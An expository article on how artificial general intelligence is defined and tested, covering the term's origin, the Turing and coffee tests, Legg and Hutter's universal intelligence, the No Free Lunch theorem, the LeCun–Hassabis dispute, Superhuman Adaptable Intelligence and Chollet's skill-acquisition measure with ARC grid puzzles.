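# Operational definitions of artificial general intelligence and the AlphaFold-invention test

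## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad competence. Narrow AI, by contrast, works on one task or one family of tasks, however well. A chess program is narrow even when it beats the world champion, because it can only play chess. An AGI would handle many kinds of task, including kinds its builders never had in mind. People disagree about how many kinds, and about how well it would have to do them. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives a common definition of AGI as a system, so far hypothetical, that does at least as well as people on nearly all cognitive tasks. METR adds that definitions vary. The same system can count as AGI under one definition and fall well short under another.

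Breadth is separate from skill. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. Ordinary use has since blurred the two ideas. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now talk of AGI mean superintelligence or consciousness. Someone who uses the word in either sense will reject a claim of AGI that someone else accepts, even if both agree about everything the system can do.

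### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but the phrase did not spread from that paper. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation.

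The term spread from a book title. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, under the working title "Real AI". In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel explained that this title was a problem because narrow AI is real AI too. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), he recalls that he emailed friends to ask for a less controversial title and that Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Springer published the book in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only later.

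The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel objected that the opposite of "strong AI" is "weak AI", an odd label for a program as strong at chess as IBM's Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis John Searle discussed, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" usefully recalled the g factor, the common element that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But Goertzel called that word problematic as well, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Generality in his sense is a matter of degree, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold.

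The name was also a criticism of the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that the name appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues were spending too much effort on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative because it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She adds that many of the supposedly narrow projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

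### Two early tests

An operational definition specifies what to observe or measure to decide whether a system qualifies. The best-known attempt predates the term AGI by half a century. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began by asking whether machines can think. He remarked that relying on the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to answering the question by Gallup poll, and he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version that became famous, the judge has to tell a machine from a human.

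Turing's imitation game gives observers something to count, but critics have said that it sets too high a bar and that it tests the wrong thing, since the machine has to fool a judge as well as show intelligence. METR cites a 2025 preprint by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which did not end the argument about AGI.

The coffee test is a physical test of general intelligence. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in an interview that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a report on a gathering that Goertzel helped to organise, turned the remark into a procedure. A robot stands at the door of an ordinary home whose owner has agreed to take part but has no special knowledge of robotics. It must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment,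 make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

The coffee test is a test of generality because nobody sets the problem up beforehand. The robot has to discover that the filters are in the second cupboard, or that this kettle has an awkward lid. Programming every movement for every kitchen in advance would be far too expensive, and the report notes that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be cheaper, so the practical route is a machine that learns. The report's guess is that a ten-year-old would need about a week of demonstrations and practice in different homes. A companion piece, Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, treats the coffee test as a special case of the "employment test", which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 and which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines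 can do acceptably.

Most later definitions left out physical tasks. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A program can meet such a definition without being able to attempt Wozniak's kitchen challenge.

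### The choices

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that the field should give up AGI as its goal. It sorts the existing definitions along two axes. One axis separates AI that can already do tasks from AI that can learn to do them. Mitchell objects to giving machines the bar exam or the SAT because a good score does not distinguish a system that reproduces its training data from one that learns flexibly.

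The other axis is scope, with four settings.

- *Anything at all.* Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, belongs here. It is an ideal that no finite system reaches.
- *Anything important*, whether or not people can do it. Goldfeder and colleagues put their own proposed replacement for AGI under this heading.
- *Anything humans can do.* Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, narrows this to pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do.
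- *Anything humans can do that is important*, which usually means work that somebody pays for. OpenAI's charter of 2018 speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Goldfeder and colleagues mention a possible third axis, from observable ability to subjective experience, but set it aside because no engineering test could show where a system lies on it.

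To produce a verdict, a definition that mentions human beings needs the two axes and also a comparator, meaning whoever the system is measured against. Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme has several: an "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms every skilled person. METR's working definition has AI automating most non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months. "Human-level" therefore covers a very wide range, from what an unskilled person can do to what an expert can do with months to spend.

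A definition also has to set a pass level. OpenAI's charter sets it at "most" work and METR at "the vast majority" of it, but neither gives a number. The DeepMind paper is more careful than most, but Scientific American notes that it doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must pass to count as general rather than narrow. The critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

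Finally, a definition has to specify whether it judges a model alone or the model with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. A language model alone turns an input into an output, and it needs a harness to do a day's work. The harness can greatly affect the score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. If the pass mark were 90%, Astra would fail with the standard harness and pass with the adapter.

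One system can also be credited with another's work. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. AGI Society sensibly concludes that abilities spread over several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

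### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system helps show how much these choices matter. It writes code as well as an expert programmer and does other desk work about as well as an ordinary adult, but it has no body. If someone teaches it an unfamiliar procedure in the afternoon, it follows the procedure competently until evening but has lost the skill by the next morning. On request, it can also gather data, write the training code and produce a specialist model for a single task.

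Under a lenient definition, a system is AGI if, with its usual tools, it can already do most kinds of desk work as well as an ordinary adult. The imaginary system meets this definition. Each row below changes only one of the five choices in this definition.

| Choice | Lenient setting | Changed to | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing or learning | Does the work already | Learns new work and keeps the skill | Fails: yesterday's lesson has gone |
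| Scope | Desk work | Anything a person can do | Fails: it cannot make the coffee |
| Comparator | An ordinary adult | A specialist in each field | Fails: it is expert only in code |
| Pass level | Most kinds of desk work | Every kind | Fails: some jobs build on what the worker learned last week |
| Thing judged | The model with its tools | The model alone | Fails: it can write a program but cannot run it or open a file |

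The system is the same in every row. The verdict can also change back. Suppose the definition requires learning, so the system fails, but any specialist model it trains counts as part of it. The specialist stores its skill in its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these persist after training. On this reading, the system can keep a skill by building a model to hold it. A critic could answer that the original model has still learned nothing, or that a training run that takes a week and a room full of processors is too slow if the definition measures speed of learning. Both objections are reasonable, and the word "learn" alone does not settle the matter.

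Verdicts on real claims are just as sensitive to the choice of definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition and one sceptical position. The systems qualified only under the performance-based family. They did not qualify under the families based on a scheme of capabilities, psychometric testing or skill acquisition, and the economic family could give no answer without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The sceptical position rejects a yes-or-no verdict. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise works better as an illustration than as a measurement. Still, the paper usefully points out that a phrase like "better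 than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves unstated which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

### AlphaFold and the systems of late 2026

The invention test is a much stricter standard, under which an AI counts as AGI only if it can independently invent a specialised tool of the same kind as AlphaFold. AlphaFold, built by DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into, based on their sequence. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists it among the systems that outperform every human at one task but are still narrow. The imaginary system can train specialists "when asked", but that may fall far short of inventing one, depending on how much the person asking has already worked out.

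The current candidates for AGI are newer than most definitions of it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, and Google's Gemini 4 family, which gained its Carbon and Neon models the same month. Which of them is strongest depends on the test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a benchmark of multi-step professional work, though FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, cautions that OpenAI chose the conditions of the comparison. The September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived were about an earlier model, GPT-6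 Astra, whose results do not automatically apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

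## The objection that no system can do everything

Some critics think that the word "general" requires an AGI to be good at everything, and that the idea fails because no finite system can be. This objection depends on what "everything" means. Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI, worked out an exact answer with Marcus Hutter.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

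On each turn, an agent acts and its environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each turn and rewards the agent for correctly predicting the number of heads. A good agent always predicts one head, which is right half the time. Legg and Hutter use rewards because, as with animals, a tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions.

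The agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense, because a short loop can print it. A long random string is complex, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will produce it.
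- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that collects half of the available reward in the simple environment gains 1/16, which is 64 times what a perfect specialist gains from the complex one.

Because of the weights, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score. Chess is one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue plays nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that only kept a table of which actions had brought rewards would score higher, since it would pick up simple regularities in many environments. They don't know where a human would rank. Much of the brain handles information from human senses, so some learning algorithms might do better. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, would get the highest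 score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 for the fifth. An intelligent agent should bet on 10, and agents that make such bets score higher under this weighting.

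No computer, however fast, can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the bigger problem is calculating K, the length of the shortest program for an environment. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to run all the shorter programs and check that none of them produces the same environment. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can tell which ones. This is the halting problem, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives it as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable.

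A practical test therefore needs a substitute. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) starts from the same difficulty, that the exact measure can't be used on real agents. Any approximation requires choices that the formula seemed to have removed, such as which environments to sample. The choice of programming language is already implicit in the formula, because the length of the shortest program depends on it. Changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but Legg and Hutter concede that the shift can change which of two agents ranks higher.

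They reply that a definition need not also serve as a test. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, yet mathematicians have a good definition of randomness. This is a fair defence of the formula as theory, but it does not help anyone decide whether a particular system is AGI. Υ also has no pass mark.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

The usual mathematical argument that no system can do everything relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version for yes-or-no questions, in which every learner averages 50% on the cases it hasn't seen.

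A small example shows why. Take three mushrooms, A, B and C, each either edible (1) or poisonous (0). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them, and each is a possible function from mushrooms to labels. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner, the copier, expects mushrooms to be alike. If A and B have the same label, it guesses that label for C, and if they differ, it guesses 0. Another learner, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite of the copier.

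| A | B | C | Copier's guess | Contrarian's guess | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Copier |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Copier |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Copier |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Contrarian |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Copier |

If all eight functions are equally likely, each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule would do better. If a learner knows that A and B are both edible, only the bottom two rows are possible. They differ only in C, so any guess about C is right in one row and wrong in the other. The same is true for every other pair of labels. More computing power would not help, because the labels of A and B contain no information about C.

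Now suppose that mushrooms in the same wood tend to be alike, so that the two functions that give all three mushrooms the same label have a probability of 35% each and the other six have 5% each. The copier is then right with probability 35 + 35 + 5 + 5 = 80% and the contrarian with probability 20%, so they are no longer tied. A copier that has seen two edible mushrooms will be right about the third seven times in eight.

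Unequal weights don't always make one learner better than another. If every function in which A is edible became twice as likely as every function in which it is poisonous, C would still be equally likely to be edible or poisonous. The weights have to make some guesses about the unseen case more likely to be right than others. They could favour the contrarian, as in a wood where the third mushroom usually breaks the pattern. A learner therefore needs assumptions that suit the problems it meets.

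Goldblum and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem without averaging. For every learner, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. The copier, for example, gets the second-to-last row wrong no matter how rare that row is. This version does rule out a learner that is best at everything.

The practical importance of the averaged version depends on what real problems are like. A uniform average gives nearly all its weight to patternless data. The chance that a random string of bits has a description 20 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in 500,000. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in a range of real datasets, often by a margin that would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They also took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays,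 rearranged the rows as images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks learned from them well enough for the team to prove that much of the networks' accuracy would carry over to new data. Even language models with random, untrained weights were biased toward simple sequences.

These experiments suggest that very different subjects share a kind of simplicity that one type of learner can exploit. This weakens the common argument that the theorem means every field needs its own purpose-built learner. But each network learned its own dataset, so the experiments don't show that a single trained system can handle all the subjects.

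Legg and Hutter had answered the theorem in much the same way in 2007. Their formula gives simple environments more weight, so a theorem about uniform averages does not apply to it. They left open whether another theorem limits how well any computable agent could score.

Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and AI at McGill University, used the theorem against AGI several years before LeCun's best-known attack on the term. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Michaël Trazzi, he argued that AGI is not a coherent concept because no algorithm can do well on every problem. His objection is sound if "general" means every possible problem, but someone who uses the word for a wide but limited range of problems can accept the theorem and still consider AGI a coherent concept.

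### LeCun and Hassabis on human intelligence

Yann LeCun rejects the common view that human beings prove general intelligence is possible. In December 2025, he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, the term really means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and seems general only to humans themselves. His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

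Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which LeCun called AGI "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason. In February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that people mistakenly think they are general because they can only imagine problems they can understand.

Demis Hassabis wrote on X, in reply to the podcast, that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning, but his claim was about what the system could learn in principle. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Hassabis counts brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, capable of learning anything computable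 given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis is right that general intelligence differs from universal intelligence. Universal intelligence covers every computable environment, and people who call humans general rarely mean that. LeCun's chess example is also weaker evidence than he suggests, because it shows only that people play far below the best possible standard. That is a limit on their skill rather than on the breadth of what they can learn. Millions of people have learned chess, along with cooking, algebra and driving.

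The Turing-machine argument also has a weakness. A home computer from the 1980s could run any program given enough time and memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. More time and memory also would not help the learner determine whether mushroom C is edible. More data would, but a learner that has to see every answer before giving it has not learned in any interesting sense.

Goldfeder and colleagues, whose paper LeCun co-wrote, answer Hassabis by pointing to limits on memory, time and attention. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, they argue, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the number of ways to label those sets "yes" or "no" has 309 digits. But almost all of those labellings have no pattern, and nobody needs a machine that learns them. The fraction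 of possible functions that people can learn is therefore poor evidence of the fraction of useful functions they can learn.

Hassabis and LeCun were much closer in their views of the systems themselves. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis thought current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that both men doubted that large language models were the path to it. By May, according to The Decoder, Hassabis believed AGI was possible within five years. Both men have a professional stake in the dispute. Hassabis leads the company that builds Gemini, while LeCun has left Meta to found a company working on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action.

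### Three criteria for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues turn LeCun's complaint into a systematic case against the existing definitions. They argue that a definition must be *feasible*, meaning that a system could meet it at least in theory. It must be *internally consistent*, so that a definition that claims generality is in fact general. It must also be *assessable*, with a clear way to measure progress and some guidance on what to try next. They then go through a list of definitions and name one fault in each, noting that some have several.

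| Definition | Fault | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | Inconsistent | Human cognition isn't general |
| Does pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do (Hassabis) | Inconsistent | Covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| Acquires new skills efficiently | Inconsistent | Its own author calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
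| Performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level (Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme) | Not feasible | Too much for finite resources |
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | No finite system can be strong in all computable environments |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, credited to the authors of the DeepMind scheme | Inconsistent | Covers only work of economic worth |
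| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | Needs tests for an ever-growing set of tasks |

The last two rows contain the same sentence from OpenAI's charter, and crediting it to the DeepMind authors looks like a mistake. Both objections to this definition could still hold, but the repetition makes the list appear to cover more definitions than it does.

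The charge of inconsistency, which accounts for four of the seven rows, is mostly about the word "general". If Hassabis had called his target "human-range AI", his definition would no longer claim to be general and the inconsistency would disappear, but the target and the systems that meet it would be the same. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply. They say that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because the belief that humans are general has led researchers to aim at imitating humans, which is too narrow a goal. That may well be good advice about what to build, but it gives no reason to think that observers can't check whether a system has human range.

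Universal intelligence is a scale, but Goldfeder and colleagues criticize it as if it were a target. Legg and Hutter's formula, Υ, gives every agent a score, however low, and does not require any system to be strong in every environment. The Kelvin scale is similarly useful even though no laboratory can reach absolute zero. A stronger objection is that nobody can compute Υ, which Goldfeder and colleagues also raise under assessability.

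### Why threshold definitions survive

Under a threshold definition, a system counts as AGI once it reaches a set level of ability. For example, a definition might list 1,000 kinds of desk work and require a system to do 900 of them as well as an ordinary adult. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't prevent a system from meeting this definition, because the 1,000 tasks are a tiny selection from all possible tasks and have a lot in common, such as reading, arithmetic and some knowledge of how people behave. The system also doesn't have to be the best at any of them, so it can qualify even if a specialist beats it at every task.

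Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument about energy that doesn't depend on the theorem. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This counts against an infinite list of unrelated tasks. With a finite list, every share stays above zero, and the same energy can serve several tasks, as when learning to read helps with hundreds of jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on related tasks together can help, but they also warn of "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for the same parts of a model and make each other worse. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each task.

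People who raise this objection also point out that some classical planning problems are intractable in the worst case, so planning well in arbitrary environments may always take a lot of computation. But the worst cases are equally hard for people, who still manage to plan weddings and build airports. An AI that only has to match people doesn't need to solve the worst cases either.

Threshold definitions have to state their tasks. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* notes that Legg and Hutter's formula remains a measure of intelligence if E, its set of environments, is made smaller. One could fill E with desk jobs, weight the jobs by how many people do them, and add a pass mark. The resulting definition would be much easier to apply, but people could dispute every choice in it.

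*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026, preprint) formalizes this dependence by treating AGI as a property that a system has only relative to a family of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. The proof that the weighting matters uses a system that does one task well and another badly. The system can pass if all the weight is on the first task, but it fails if all the weight is on the second. A statement that a system "is AGI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, weighting, scoring and resources.

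Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the weighting can overturn a verdict, but the proof supports this only for systems already close to the pass mark. If a definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on almost none, about 5% of the total weight would have to shift onto tasks it can't do before it failed the definition. That small changes can overturn the verdict on a borderline system is still a real problem, and a good reason to publish the list of tasks before running the test.

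The objection does rule out AGI if the term means a machine that can do literally anything, however much computing power its builders have. As Majumdar points out, the halting problem is well defined, but no algorithm can solve it. No learner is best at everything either. The definitions that companies and forecasters use don't require universal ability.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to stop pursuing generality and build specialized systems. Their example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein structures because its builders chose the architecture and training for that one task. They argue that a system that also had to fold laundry would be unlikely to match AlphaFold on proteins. They see the same pattern in evolution and markets, where organisms and firms suited to their own niche tend to outcompete generalists.

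They reconcile this with the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise. In future, builders may need to know less about proteins to make a good protein-folding system, but the system would still gain from concentrating on proteins.

Those who make this argument say that a combined system could still keep up with the specialist if it specialised internally, for example by sending protein questions to a part of itself that handles nothing else. Some large models already route each input to a subset of their parameters. From the outside, a system containing a protein specialist and a laundry specialist would look like one system that does both. A general system might also build a specialist when it needs one. AlphaFold's success is good evidence that specialising improves performance, but an AGI could specialise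 in either of these ways.

They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills and tasks. They say this is closest to the work of the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, but they reject his use of humans as the benchmark.

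SAI counts abilities that no human has, and it doesn't go out of date each time a model masters another exam. By the paper's own three criteria, though, it is not clearly better than the definitions it would replace.

To argue that SAI is feasible, the paper relies on the move from doing tasks to learning them. But the No Free Lunch theorem is about learning, and it applies equally to systems that adapt and systems that arrive fully trained. SAI avoids this problem because its scope covers only what humans can do and what is useful. A threshold definition can limit its scope in the same way. The word "useful" excludes an infinity of pointless tasks, but Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined it. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria and leave the choice to others.

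Assessing SAI is no easier. Showing that a system can learn any human task requires testing it on a great many tasks, which is the paper's complaint about OpenAI's wording. A tester could sample tasks at random, but could also do that for OpenAI's definition. Speed also needs a unit. Suppose one system masters a board game in two hours by playing ten million simulated games, and another takes two days but needs only fifty games. The first is faster if speed is measured in time, but the second is faster if it is measured in games played. The paper gives no rule for choosing between these measures, and no speed at which a system would qualify as SAI.

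The choice of when to start measuring learning time matters even more for current systems. A language model can learn an unfamiliar legal citation format from two examples in seconds, far faster than a trainee lawyer, if we measure from the moment the user types the request. But if we include the model's training, it needed months and an enormous quantity of text, while the trainee needed only a few years of reading.

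However one measures the time, no system of late 2026 is known to satisfy the full definition. "Any task humans can do" includes physical tasks, and Hindustan Times reported that LeCun told his audience in February that no robot could yet do what a cat can do. He also described language models as largely stores of accumulated knowledge and called adaptability the hallmark of true intelligence. In May, The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience.

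Both remarks predate GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. Those scores make it hard to argue that such systems can't adapt at all, but they cover only one family of tasks and don't show whether a system can keep a new skill and build on it over months of work.

AlphaFold would do very badly as an SAI. It predicts protein structures extremely well but cannot set out to learn anything else. People at DeepMind did the adapting when they picked the problem, designed the network and trained it. To deserve a high score for adaptability, a system would have to do much of that work itself, and quickly.

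## Definitions based on learning new skills

Learning-based definitions are based on how quickly or efficiently a system acquires new skills. The definition behind the ARC-AGI tests comes from François Chollet, whose work is also the closest to Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a high score on a task known in advance reveals little, because developers can build the answers into the system or give it practically unlimited practice. He therefore treats skill as a product of intelligence and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the task differs from what it has encountered.

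### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's score:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in a chosen range.

- *Value* is how much the tester cares about the task.
- *Skill* is the level the system reaches, usually a pass level that the tester sets in advance.
- *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a working solution that the learner still has to find once it has the simplest program that handles every training case.
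- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that the learner receives and that is new to it. If a quick learner has absorbed everything after 10 lessons, the next 90 don't count, but a slow learner that needs all 100 is charged for all of them.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line, in an example where the simplest rule that fits the past cases fails on a new one. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is "true above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right.

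The formula distinguishes between learners that an ordinary exam would rank as equal. Suppose three learners reach the same skill on the same task, with value and skill set to 1, generalisation difficulty set to 0.5, and both priors and experience counted in examples.

| Learner | Priors, in examples | Examples needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 10 | 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025 |
| Slow | 10 | 10,000 | 0.5 ÷ 10,010 ≈ 0.00005 |
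| Prepared | 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 ÷ 10,010 ≈ 0.00005 |

The quick learner scores about 500 times higher than the slow one. The prepared learner also needs only 10 examples, but its builders had already given it knowledge equivalent to 10,000 examples, so it scores no higher than the slow learner. It would score even lower in the full formula, because less of the task is new to it, which lowers the generalisation difficulty.

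The language model that learned a legal citation format from two examples resembles the prepared learner, since its training included many citations. Chollet's measure counts training against a system if it is relevant to the task and almost ignores the rest. This is reasonable, but nobody can say how much of an internet-sized training set is relevant to a new task. The exact quantities are also incomputable because, like Legg and Hutter's formula, they depend on Kolmogorov complexity.

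Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the range of tasks. He accepts that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but bad at finding the longest one. He still recommends measuring machines on human tasks, because testers know how to assess only those. Like Goertzel, he treats general intelligence as a matter of degree.

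*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A retired judge who gives shrewd advice without learning anything new seems intelligent, but the advice doesn't raise her score under Chollet's formula. Chollet wanted a definition researchers could use to decide what to build and test, and he didn't claim it was the one true definition.

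### Grid puzzles

Alongside the definition, Chollet introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. To compare people and machines fairly, he designed it to require only knowledge that people seem to have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with a little counting and geometry. The puzzles contain no words or arrows.

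Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, up to 30 cells by 30. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. In an invented example, two inputs each contain a closed blue outline, and the outputs show the inside filled with yellow. In a third pair, the outline has a gap and nothing changes. The new input contains five outlines, and the solver must fill only the closed ones. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old rules doesn't help.

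ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. A harder version of the invented puzzle might put one, two or three dots beside each outline and add a key in the corner that matches each number of dots to a colour. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, people take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

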